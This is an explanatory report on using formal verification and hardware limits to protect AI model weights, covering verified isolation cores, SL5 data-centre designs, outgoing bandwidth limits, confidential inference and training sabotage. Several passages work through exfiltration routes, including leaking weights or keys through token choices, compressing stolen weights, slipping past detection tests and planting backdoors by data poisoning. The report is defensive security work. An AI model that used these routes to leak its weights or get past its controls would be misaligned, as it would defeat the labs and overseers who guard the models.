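The table lists the software from the lowest layer up. The sizes are rough estimates, and the last column gives a suggested rule worth proving. GPU kernels, in the eighth row, are small programs that run on accelerators and are unrelated to operating-system kernels.

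| Part | Lines of code | How often it changes | What people have verified | A useful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Thousands to tens of thousands | Never, for the part inside the chip | Boot code of Amazon's servers, at least in part | Run only code with a valid signature |
| Device firmware | Tens of thousands to millions, mostly secret | Every few months | Arm's confidential-computing firmware, in part | The device touches only the memory assigned to it |
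| Hypervisor | Tens of thousands for a minimal core, far more with every feature | The core, rarely | seL4, SeKVM, much of Amazon's isolation engine | One virtual machine can't read or change another's memory |
| Host operating system | About 30 million for Linux | Every two months | Small pieces, such as zlib | No program can make the kernel corrupt its memory |
| Accelerator driver | Around a million | Monthly | Very little | Nothing the accelerator writes can damage the host |
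| Network and storage | Thousands for an encryption protocol, far more for file systems | Protocols rarely, drivers often | A network card driver, research file systems | Data leaves only in encrypted form; saved data survives a crash |
| Cryptography and key management | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Algorithms rarely | Many standard algorithms | Results match the standard; only approved machines get keys |
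| Compilers and GPU kernels | Millions for a compiler, up to thousands for a GPU kernel | GPU kernels weekly | CompCert; little for GPU kernels | Compiled code does what the source says; results stay within a stated error |
| Training framework | Millions | Daily, including the lab's own code | Almost nothing | Loading a checkpoint restores the same weights |
| Cluster scheduler | Millions | Several times a year | A few controllers | No unapproved job runs on a machine that holds weights |
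| Access control | Thousands, plus thousands of rules | The rules, daily | Tools that check the rules, such as Zelkova | Only listed people can read checkpoints |

Boot code is an attractive target for verification because a proof about code inside a chip lasts as long as the chip. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, when one of Amazon's cloud servers starts, a security chip holds the keys to the next stage of software. If anything has changed, the data stays encrypted and Amazon takes the server out of service. This check confirms that the boot code is the original, but the original could contain a mistake, so AWS also applied formal methods to it. Huang's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (2026) describes similar work on firmware at Intel and warns that a single defect in firmware can undermine all the protection above it. A lab can't verify the boot code or firmware on most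 of its devices because it doesn't have the source code.

Near the top of the stack, the difficulty is deciding what to prove. The research project Anvil verified a liveness property for some cluster controllers: they eventually bring a cluster into the state its administrator asked for. A lab guarding its weights would also need a safety property, because a scheduler that eventually runs every job could still run one on the wrong machine.

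For training code that changes every day, testing may be the better choice for now. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of the testing library Hypothesis describes gaps between the property people want, the specification, the code and reality. Hypothesis skips the specification and tests the property directly on the code. For example, an engineer could write that loading a checkpoint must restore the saved weights, and Hypothesis would test this on many generated cases. Passing these tests is a weaker guarantee than a proof, but there is no proof to repair each time the code changes.

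### Amazon's isolation engine

Since most of the stack will stay unverified, the usual strategy is to verify a small core and make everything else ask it for access. The theorem about such a core has this form:

for every sequence of requests from the rest of the system, the protected data stays hidden and unchanged

This covers every sequence of requests, including those an attacker would send after taking over the rest of the system. The other software can therefore be any size and contain any number of faults, provided it can reach the data only through the core.

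Amazon has done this on a large scale. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers split up the company's hypervisor. The old hypervisor kept customers' virtual machines apart, but it also contained device drivers and business features, and nobody had designed it for verification. The engineers wrote a new Rust program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that only enforces isolation. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly and must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

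In December 2025, Mulligan (2025) announced the result to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL. Amazon offered the engine to all customers in June 2026, on servers with its Graviton5 processor, and customers can't turn the engine off. By then the models and proofs had grown to 330,000 lines.

Amazon's engineers proved that the verified requests do what their specifications state, always finish, and cause no memory errors. Their method would have caught the mistake in the faulty gateway. For each operation, it calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the operation to go well. For the gateway's sum in 32-bit arithmetic, that is

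sent + len < 2³²

The engineer then has to derive this from the two conditions guaranteed when a message arrives, sent ≤ B and len < 2³². It doesn't follow when B is four billion, so the proof fails at that line. The repaired gateway calculates B − sent instead, which requires only that sent ≤ B.

The engineers separately proved confidentiality in the form of noninterference, the property seL4's developers also used. It requires, for example, that the engine wipe memory before another virtual machine gets it, but lets a virtual machine release some information on purpose. A separate integrity theorem guarantees that operations on one virtual machine don't affect the private state of another.

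The engine has been only partly verified, although Mulligan wrote that it behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving, say the proofs cover the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests, and part of the code that handles failed memory accesses. They plan to add the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller. Accelerators and fast network cards plug into a server through PCI, so the proofs do not yet cover the part that an AI lab would need most.

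The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. A lab that rents these servers should ask for that access, because otherwise it has to rely on Amazon's description of what the theorems state.

The engine shows that a verified software core can run on a modern server. It runs on Graviton5, which has 192 processor cores, whereas every seL4 proof covers just one. Amazon used two further tools to prove the engine's locks correct. The locks matter because the confidentiality proof treats each request as a single step, but requests from different cores overlap on a real machine. Amazon Science has promised to explain later how the engineers reasoned about concurrent code.

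Amazon's engineers name the SeKVM hypervisor as one of their inspirations. Columbia Engineering presented it in 2021 as the first real-world multiprocessor system with a proof of correctness and security. Amazon was the first to run a verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

### Arm's confidential-computing firmware

Arm, whose processor designs are used in Graviton and many other chips, has applied the same strategy in firmware. Its confidential-computing system runs protected virtual machines called realms. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls the tables that determine which physical memory each realm can use. The ordinary hypervisor, which is untrusted, has to go through the monitor for anything that affects a realm. The system also provides attestation for each realm and its platform.

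Several teams have examined this firmware. *RealmEye* (2026) summarises an early project that verified the monitor's specification and a prototype by combining theorem proving, model checking and tests for concurrency errors. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, then ran a different model checker directly on the source code, because relying on one tool might miss some bugs. They report that the checker could identify violations of the specification in a reasonable time. A server's firmware may differ from the version these teams checked, so a lab would have to find out which version its machines run and whether anyone has repeated the checks on it.

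The monitor also depends on an even more privileged program, which switches the processor between the protected and the ordinary world. A fault in that program could defeat the monitor.

Both Arm's monitor and Amazon's engine leave scheduling to the untrusted hypervisor. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor can therefore stop a virtual machine from running, but can't read its memory. For a lab, that would turn a possible theft into a delay, which is better unless the attacker's goal is to delay the lab's work.

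### Cryptography and keys

Cryptographic code is probably the easiest part of the stack to verify. A published standard defines the correct output, and the algorithms are short and stay the same for years. SRI International (2025), a research institute, lists cryptographic libraries and separation kernels (minimal programs that only enforce isolation) among the things engineers now verify "almost routinely". The errors in libcrux suggest this is a little optimistic, but Firefox and Linux have used verified code from HACL* for years.

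The developers of such libraries usually prove memory safety and that the results match the standard. The better ones also prove that the code doesn't leak its keys through timing. Write trace(k, m) for the list of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses when it processes message *m* with key *k*. The rule is

trace(k₁, m) = trace(k₂, m) for any two keys of the same length

A program breaks this rule if it uses part of the key as a table index, because another program could learn the index from the cache. The list must also include the inputs of any instruction whose duration depends on them. Otherwise the proof would not rule out leaks like KyberSlash, which came from a division.

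The rule doesn't protect against someone with a probe on the memory bus. Two keys can produce the same list of addresses while the values at those addresses differ, and the TEE.fail attackers exploited repeated values. The proofs usually don't cover the random numbers that keys come from. They also can't stop another program from misusing a correct library, for example by encrypting two messages with the same packet number, as in the attack on Wi-Fi.

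A lab would have to write and verify its own program for releasing keys, since the rules depend on the lab. The specification could be short:

release the key to machine *x* only if *x*'s attestation is valid, its code is on the approved list, and *x* is on the lab's list of machines

The last condition guards against forged attestations like those in the TEE.fail attack.

Encrypted connections between machines are another good target. Galois is attempting to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of code that handle the handshake in Linux's version of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. It wants to prove with AI assistance that this code follows the protocol and is memory-safe, or document exactly where the tools fall short. The attempt is interesting because the code is already in use and its programmers didn't write it to be verified, whereas Amazon designed its engine for verification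 from the start.

For the smallest components, starting from scratch may be easier. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a complete stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Each layer is verified to some degree, though the standard varies. The author is a formal-methods specialist who had built a proof system years earlier, and doesn't claim that others could repeat the result. But an AI lab could hire such a specialist to build its gateway.

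### Software that runs the model

Software that answers customers' requests has to handle the weights all day, and it may be easier to verify than its size suggests. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a language model has an unusually clean specification. Its next token is a mathematical function of the weights W and the tokens so far:

next token = f(W, t₁, …, tₙ)

Keystone, a project involving researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, aims to build software that runs language models and has machine-checked proofs of its correctness. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the project and wants components good enough for real use. ARIA argues that AI can be used in this work because a checker examines the result, so "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

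A proof of this kind could also help protect the weights, because a server that sent out part of the weights file would not be returning f(W, t₁, …, tₙ). Noninterference, by contrast, does not distinguish a genuine answer from a piece of the file.

Rounding makes the formula less exact than it looks. In the 16-bit format from the bit-flip example, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so the computer can't store 2,049 and rounds it down:

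(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

GPU kernels add up thousands of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same prompt can give slightly different results. A specification could fix the order, which would slow the kernels down, or it could allow an error of up to ε in each token's score. With that tolerance, if the scores of the two best tokens differ by less than 2ε, the specification may allow the server to output either one.

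An attacker who controls the server could use this freedom to leak secrets, one bit per free choice. If one token in 100 allows such a choice, leaking a terabyte of weights would take 800 trillion tokens, which is far too many to be practical. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 25,600 tokens, or a few dozen long answers, so the server should not hold long-lived keys. Most servers also pick tokens partly at random, which gives an attacker many more choices. The specification should therefore require random numbers from a source the server can't influence.

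### Accelerators

A verified core protects data by controlling which memory each program can reach. This works for the host's main processor, but an accelerator has its own processors, firmware and memory, and it holds the weights unencrypted during training. A core on the host can't observe what happens inside the accelerator. *RealmEye* notes that AI programs increasingly rely on accelerators, which Arm's confidential computing doesn't natively cover.

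Verifying the driver would be a large job. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver but not of the card's firmware, so outsiders can't prove that the two work together correctly. They could aim for a simpler rule that treats the card as an enemy:

for every value the card writes, the driver changes only memory that belongs to the driver

Proving this requires no knowledge of the firmware. The rule would have stopped the last step of GPUBreach, in which the attack moves from the card to the host. It wouldn't stop malicious firmware from reading the weights, because they are already on the card.

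Researchers can verify more when the hardware design is open. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a case study of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design. The case study examines whether an unauthorised request could get through the module that receives requests to change the accelerator's settings. A lab would want to verify this sort of property, but the case study covers only that one module, and the paper finds that the field still lacks good benchmarks and suitable ways to describe accelerators. Only the manufacturers could do the same work on the chips that frontier labs buy.

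The settings of the whole machine also matter because they determine which devices can access which memory. *Sockeye* (2025) describes how to use the chips' reference manuals to find bugs in these settings and prove properties of them, so the results depend on the manuals being accurate.

A more practical approach is for the lab to put the accelerator, its driver, Linux and the training code in one virtual machine, assume that an attacker controls all of it, and verify the core that restricts what leaves the virtual machine. That core has to manage the PCI devices and the IOMMU correctly. Amazon hasn't yet verified PCI device management, and seL4's proofs don't cover the IOMMU.

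Even if both gaps closed, a border around a single machine would be too small. Accelerators in a cluster exchange data over their own links without going through the host's processor, so a core on the host can't inspect that traffic. A compromised accelerator could pass the weights to another machine with weaker controls on outgoing data. The border has to enclose every accelerator on the same links, perhaps tens of thousands of them, with the verified programs at the few points where data leaves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes this approach for whole sites, with verified protocols between separate zones.

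### The cost in speed

The slowdown in verified software comes from the structure that makes it verifiable, such as extra checks on each request and the copying of data between partitions. The proof itself adds no running time because it is checked before the program runs.

Amazon's figures don't reveal how large this effect is. InfoQ (2026) reports that the database company ClickHouse got a 36% speed-up on Graviton5 servers without changing its code, and that Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, got 36% more work out of each core. These comparisons are with the previous processor, so they combine the benefit of a new chip with the cost of the isolation engine. If the engine slowed everything by 5%, the chip alone would have given ClickHouse

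1.36 / 0.95 ≈ 1.43

or a 43% improvement. Customers who simply moved to the new servers wouldn't have noticed.

There appear to be no published measurements of a verified hypervisor on a large training cluster, but a simple calculation shows what to look for. Let *h* be the share of each training step during which the accelerators wait for the host, and *x* the amount by which isolation slows the host. The whole step then becomes slower by

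h × x

Suppose, hypothetically, that accelerators spend 4% of their time waiting for the host. Making the host 25% slower would then slow training by 1%. The host's share of the time should be small in a well-run cluster, because the accelerators do the arithmetic. On 100,000 accelerators, though, a 1% slowdown is like losing 1,000 of them.

Protecting the links between accelerators could cost more. If a cluster spends 30% of each step waiting for data from other accelerators, and encryption makes that traffic 10% slower, training slows by 3%. A $200 million run would then cost $6 million more, and a 90-day run would take almost three days longer. Error correction can slow training by about as much.

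Irregular delays are worse than the averages suggest. In most large training runs, the machines work in step and wait for the slowest one. If isolation makes each of 5,000 machines pause in one step out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of them pauses in a given step is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

so nearly every step takes as long as a step with a pause. A lab should therefore measure the longest delays as well as the average. It can avoid many of them by giving each training machine a single job, so that the core rarely has to step in. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that Amazon limits how much critical hardware its customers share, although its reason is security. The gateway and the key-release program hardly affect training speed, because they do no work during most steps.

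### Where experts rank verification

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, ranks formal verification fairly high, at ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor, so the infrastructure around them needs guarantees that hold under all conditions. It says verification can't remove every risk, but predicts that AI coding agents will make it practical for many more components.

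A year earlier, *Expert Survey* (2025) had asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, and multiplied the two average scores to measure how promising each area was:

promise = importance × tractability

Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a product of 19.7 out of a possible 25. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the experts generally preferred practical evaluation to theoretical work. Some of the averages seem to come from only four ratings, so small differences in rank mean little.

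The formula also gives hard problems much lower scores. An area with the highest importance, 5, and a tractability of 2 scores 10, about half the score of agent monitoring. Formal verification of large systems would have looked like such an area in May 2025. Since then, AI has written proofs about 123 libraries in a few weeks. If experts now raised its tractability from 2 to 4, its score would double to 20 with no change in importance. That change would be reasonable for key-release programs and isolation cores. It would be much harder to defend for accelerator firmware, because AI provers need access to the code and it is secret.

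## Can a data centre built around verified parts keep the weights from being stolen?

A lab can't yet verify its accelerators, but it can enclose them and control what enters and leaves the enclosure. Two designs from 2026 do this for whole sites. RAND's design is for a data centre that only runs finished models, while the one by Thiergart and colleagues also covers the training and research that produce them.

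### A site that only answers questions

In August 2026, RAND proposed a "secure inference data centre" (inference means running a trained model to get answers). Its strictly separate partitions are connected by data diodes and formally verified protocols. A data diode physically limits data to one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software at the receiving end can send anything back.

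In such a site, a question could enter through an inbound diode. A small verified program would check that it was well formed and not too long, then pass it to the partition that holds the weights, where the model would compute an answer. A second verified program would check the answer's format and length before it left through an outbound diode. The partition with the weights would have no other connections.

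The diodes can't stop an answer from containing stolen weights, because answers have to leave the building. But even an attacker who controls every program inside can't send data out through the inbound line. The diodes also prevent a sender from learning whether a message arrived. If the line loses one message in 1,000, sending each message three times reduces the loss to about one in a billion, provided the losses are independent.

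Comer, of RAND, and Young, a security consultant, describe a similar exercise in their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They listed every step in running an AI data centre, removed the unnecessary ones, and worked out what constraints the rest needed. The result was a special-purpose site with fixed software, few people on the premises, restricted deliveries, and a service that may be slow or intermittent. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

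Fixed software suits verification well but most customers badly. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND describes the site as an SL5 facility that could be built today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it said SL5 was not yet achievable. These statements are compatible because running a fixed model is a much narrower task than everything else a lab does. But RAND also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its confidence is based on the individual parts, not on tests of a finished site.

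### An isolated network for research

Thiergart and colleagues design their SL5 network for staff who need to train models, study them and change code. The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, so it can't serve the public. It can cover several sites, including offices, if each one meets the physical security rules.

This network contains weight enclaves, isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in one building, and no network line may connect two enclaves directly. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for content designed to attack AI models and people review whatever the tools flag. Code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Results leave over a line whose hardware limits its speed, and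 anything too large for that line must travel on encrypted disks.

A thief would have to get the weights out of the enclave and then out of the SL5 network. The second step might be easier because the wider network runs experimental code that hasn't passed full human review, although the draft confines that code to environments with limited privileges.

None of the draft's current controls requires a lab to formally prove anything about its software. Code for the enclaves needs testing and evaluation, and the encryption devices between sites need a government certificate. The closest the draft comes is listing accelerator programs "verified to not exfiltrate data" as one possible approach, without defining "verified". The NIST catalogue the draft builds on has optional controls that call for formal models and proofs, but the draft doesn't include them.

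### How long a theft would take

The speed limit on the outgoing line is the draft's last defence, meant to hold even if an attacker controls everything inside the enclave. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file in bits / speed of the line in bits per second

A model with a trillion one-byte weights has 8 × 10¹² bits. The table's second column shows how much text the same line could carry at two bytes per token.

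| Speed limit | Tokens per second | Time to send the whole file | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 625 million | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 16 Mbit/s | 1 million | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 62,500 | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 6,250 | 2.5 years | 58 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 625 | 25 years | 1.6 years |

The last column matters because a thief can compress the file before sending it. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found in 2024 that attackers could compress weights by a factor of up to 16 with little loss. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs fast, but a thief can take time to decompress the file. If the ratio refers to weights stored in 16 bits, the compressed file uses about one bit per weight, and a file that already uses 8 bits per weight would shrink only eightfold. At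 100 kbit/s, the theft would then take 116 days instead of 58.

A limit is useful only if the lab notices the theft in time. If a thief uses the whole line and the lab needs *d* seconds to react, the loss is at most

speed × d

At 1 Mbit/s, a thief who goes unnoticed for a week would get about 76 gigabytes. That is less than 8% of the original file but more than the whole 62.5-gigabyte compressed file. At 100 kbit/s, the thief would get about an eighth of the compressed file.

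The limit also has to apply to all copies of the model together. If a lab keeps the same weights at 50 sites and gives each a 1 Mbit/s line, a thief who breaks into all of them can take a different fiftieth from each and finish in less than two days, even without compression. Thiergart and colleagues allow several enclaves at different sites, so a lab would have to divide a single bandwidth limit among them. They don't specify the speed, which would depend on the size of the model and the attackers a lab expects.

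Small secrets can leave through any of these lines. The documents Linwei Ding took from Google, roughly six megabytes of text, would take eight minutes to send at 100 kbit/s. RAND has a separate scale for protecting research ideas, with 44 attack routes. A lab's smaller models and add-ons can leak the same way. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about research on outgoing limits, considers a private 100-megabyte add-on that adapts a public model to a company's needs. If the company's normal traffic is a gigabyte a day, a thief using all of that capacity could take the add-on in 2.4 hours.

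### Serving customers over a slow line

A lab that sells access to its model has to send out a lot of text. A million tokens per second is about 16 Mbit/s, and data stolen at that rate would add up to the whole trillion-byte model in about six days. The byte-counting gateway, with its allowance of four billion bytes, would cut customers off after 33 minutes. A commercial service therefore needs an allowance that renews, which means limiting the speed as well as the total.

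A thief would do better to use the spare capacity that the lab keeps for busy periods than to take the whole 16 Mbit/s that customers use, which would leave no room for answers and draw complaints within minutes. If the line can carry 20 Mbit/s and customers use 16 on average, the remaining 4 Mbit/s would carry the uncompressed file in 23 days. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping little spare capacity, but some customers will then wait at busy times.

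Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests a way to lower the limit without losing customers. Text compresses better than weights do, so a lab can compress the model's answers inside the protected area and decompress them outside. In 2024 Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that this would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

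In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how far the text can shrink. A language model can compress text well because it predicts each next token, and predictable tokens need few bits. On real conversations with chatbots, a general model reduced the text to 18% of its size, and versions adapted to particular subjects reduced it to about 9%. At 10%, a million tokens per second would fit into 1.6 Mbit/s, and stealing the uncompressed weights at that rate would take 58 days.

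The post also reports tests of a much stricter method. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and then gets ten yes-or-no replies from a stronger model inside, so only ten bits leave the protected area. An ordinary answer to a hard mathematics problem takes about 18,000 bits. At 1,000 answers per second, the line would need 10 kbit/s. But on harder benchmarks the small model closed 7% to 38% of the performance gap with the stronger model, and the method is described in the post as not ready for real use.

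The program that compresses the answers doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the line limits whatever comes out of it. The program that unpacks them outside is a better candidate for verification, because an attacker inside could send it data that no compressor produced and exploit a memory error to gain a foothold outside.

A lab can also check whether answers are genuine by recomputing some of them with the approved weights and looking for tokens the model shouldn't have chosen. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that the lab can consult after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. On four models, the test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random numbers the server used to pick tokens. Some attackers who knew them escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a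 bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token and a million tokens per second, the uncompressed model would take eight and a half years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens.

### Hardware or verified software at each border

Simple hardware guarantees the speed limit more strongly than verified software does. A line that physically can't carry more than 1 Mbit/s keeps to that limit whatever software runs at either end, while the proof that sent ≤ B also depends on the processor, the memory and the boot code. NIST likewise says, in the text behind one of the draft's controls, that hardware mechanisms "provide greater strength of mechanism" than software ones. This applies only if the hardware is simple. Many devices sold as hardware limiters contain a processor with its own firmware, which the lab would have to trust.

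But a slow line can't distinguish one message from another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message that leaves must match a request that came in:

answers sent ≤ requests received

This rule is about as easy to prove as the gateway's byte limit. It prevents hijacked servers from sending anything until they receive a request from outside. If each answer is limited to 8,000 bytes, stealing the trillion-byte file without compression takes at least 125 million requests, which would be conspicuous if the lab checks who its customers are.

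Verified software can also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages. The gateway could send one packet of fixed size every hundredth of a second, filling it with random padding when there is nothing to send, so that an observer learns nothing from the timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring data centres, includes a gateway device that removes timing signals and data hidden in message headers. It also puts taps on every wire that leaves the site to record a short digital fingerprint of all traffic, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check it. The design is for an operator and an outside inspector who don't trust each other, and it doesn't rely on any processor that both would have to trust.

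| Border | What simple hardware can guarantee | What verified software can add | Which should carry the main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entering the site | Nothing leaves by this route | Only well-formed requests get in | Hardware for direction, software for content |
| Data leaving the enclave | A maximum speed | A maximum total; one answer per request | Hardware, with software as a second limit |
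| Release of decryption keys | The keys stay inside a chip | Only approved machines and code get them | Software |
| Host and accelerator | The host can't read the accelerator's memory | A hostile accelerator can't damage the host | Hardware, if the accelerator supports it |
| Copies on disk | A locked room and encrypted disks | No export without two approvals | Both |

Using both the gateway and the slow line at the exit is worthwhile because they fail for different reasons. The line is still slow if an attacker defeats the gateway's software, and the gateway still counts outgoing data if a technician replaces the line with a faster one.

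### Confidential inference

A border around the building doesn't help much if the lab rents the building or distrusts its own administrators. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (an AI security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to run a model on a machine whose operator can't read the weights.

A key service releases the decryption key for the weights only to a server that attests to running approved code. The server then decrypts the weights inside a protected area of its memory. Users can encrypt their questions in the same way, so that the operator can't read those either. The server must decrypt both the weights and the questions to run the model, because computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models.

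The accelerator has to be included in the protected area, and there are three ways to do it:

- The accelerator attests for itself and receives the key directly. The host only passes on encrypted data that it can't read.
- The host's protected area decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so both have to be trustworthy.
- The accelerator has no protection of its own, and the host's protected area is extended to include it.

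The first arrangement has the smallest trusted computing base and would suit a verified design best, because that base excludes the host's software. That leaves the accelerator and its secret firmware, which outsiders can't verify.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list what RAND expects of such a system at SL4 and SL5. The protected area must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must originate inside it and stay there, and someone must audit and sign the code that runs there. The audit must ensure that the code doesn't leak the weights, and a proof would be the most thorough audit. Current processors don't meet the physical requirement, because attacks like TEE.fail can forge the attestations that the key service relies on.

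The paper covers only inference on a single machine and leaves out backups of the weights, the links between accelerators, and training. NVIDIA says its latest accelerators can encrypt the links among up to eight of them, and that inference with confidential computing reaches up to 98% of normal speed. That speed is a best case, and a training cluster has thousands of accelerators. Still, if the slowdown is close to 2%, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off.

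### Safe steps that add up to a leak

Signing every program doesn't fully determine what a machine will do, because an attacker may be able to choose the order in which approved programs run. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hijacked host could combine small, individually harmless operations to get data out, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Similarly, in the earlier example of the log that opened a second route to the network, two reasonable changes together defeated the gateway.

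Checking each operation separately therefore isn't enough. With 50 approved operations, there are almost 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten, too many to test. Formal verification suits this problem because a theorem can cover every sequence of requests, as Amazon's theorem does for its isolation engine. But the designers must first specify what the operations are allowed to reveal, which has to include the model's answers.

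The draft mentions two simpler approaches. Firmware on the accelerator could accept operations only in one approved order. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few large programs, which leaves an attacker fewer pieces to rearrange. They would then verify that the programs don't leak data, either alone or together. Both approaches work best when the machine runs the same workload all day.

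### Why research is harder to protect

A server that answers questions does the same thing all day, but researchers constantly need to do something new. They change the training code, inspect the weights, and run experiments that nobody planned a week earlier. If an engineer needs ten attempts to find a bug, and each new version takes four hours to test and sign before it can enter the enclave, the search takes a working week. Without the delay, it might take an hour.

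Thiergart and colleagues try to keep most of this work out of the enclaves. Models in an enclave can design experiments, and weaker models in the wider SL5 network can write and run the code. To save capacity on the outgoing line, the lab can summarise results before sending them, or remove the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If nine-tenths of a model's output is reasoning, removing it lets ten times as many answers through. People checking the model's work could then read the reasoning only inside the enclave.

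Training one model at several sites is the hardest case. The sites have to exchange updates about as large as the model, and at 1 Mbit/s a trillion-byte update would take three months. The draft gives the speculative example of couriers carrying disks between the sites once a day. It says that such training may not be feasible under its rules, and raises the question of whether any long-distance line could be made secure enough against a state to justify relaxing them.

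The task force also doesn't know whether accelerators with the required protections will be available in time, or whether a lab's own certification of its buildings would provide much assurance compared with a government's. The first version concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so that the 2028 or 2029 target remains achievable. Once those are in place, the task force wants a lab to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

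### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described these limits as "preliminary", and the company expected them to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very hard to take a model before someone noticed. An early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why.

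An employee who needs access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. However, a May 2025 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers these protections must stop. The policy had previously excluded only some sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic considers insiders sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Requiring a second person's approval should make theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will stop them.

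Limits are also harder to enforce in buildings someone else owns. The critical essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* uses the regions where Claude is available to argue that Anthropic's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If so, the combined speed of all the outgoing lines matters more than the limit at any one site.

Anthropic has also looked into stricter isolation. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, the candidate projects in February 2026 included a small imitation of a highly secure research environment and a study of using confidential computing throughout model development. Anthropic chose the imitation environment, along with a method for checking that a model's answers come from the approved weights. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By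 October it had built prototypes and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though without matching physical security. It has not published the measurements. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

Starting with inference makes sense because fixed software and a slow line disrupt it the least. But the SL5 draft is mainly for labs close to automating AI research, and Anthropic considers it plausible in the same roadmap that its systems could do that research as early as the start of 2027. If that happens, the most valuable weights will spend at least a year on research networks that don't yet meet SL5. In the meantime, a lab could put the machines that hold them behind a slow line and a verified gateway, since neither requires new chips or buildings.

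## Can verified software prevent sabotage of training?

A slow line and a byte-counting gateway make it hard to get a model out of a data centre, but a saboteur only has to get data in, and a small amount can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 420,000 tokens of text to plant backdoors in language models (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger). At two bytes per token, a line limited to 100 kbit/s could carry that text into the data centre in about a minute.

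A saboteur can damage a training run by poisoning the data or by altering the training code, for instance by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Someone with access to storage can tamper with a checkpoint before the run reloads it, or swap it for a model trained elsewhere. Hardware can return wrong results because a chip is defective or because an attacker is flipping bits in its memory. An attacker can also stop the run or keep interrupting it. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent any of these problems.

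Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model worse from attacks that make it serve the attacker. They consider the first kind fairly easy to detect, because developers run benchmarks and record the model's prediction error at each checkpoint. These checks work for a sudden drop in performance, but slow damage to a new frontier model is harder to notice because nobody knows how good the undamaged model would have been.

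### A record of the whole run

Write S₀ for the state from which training starts, Sᵢ for the state after step *i*, xᵢ for the batch of data used in that step, and T for the approved training program. The lab wants to establish that

Sᵢ = T(Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for every step *i* from 1 to N

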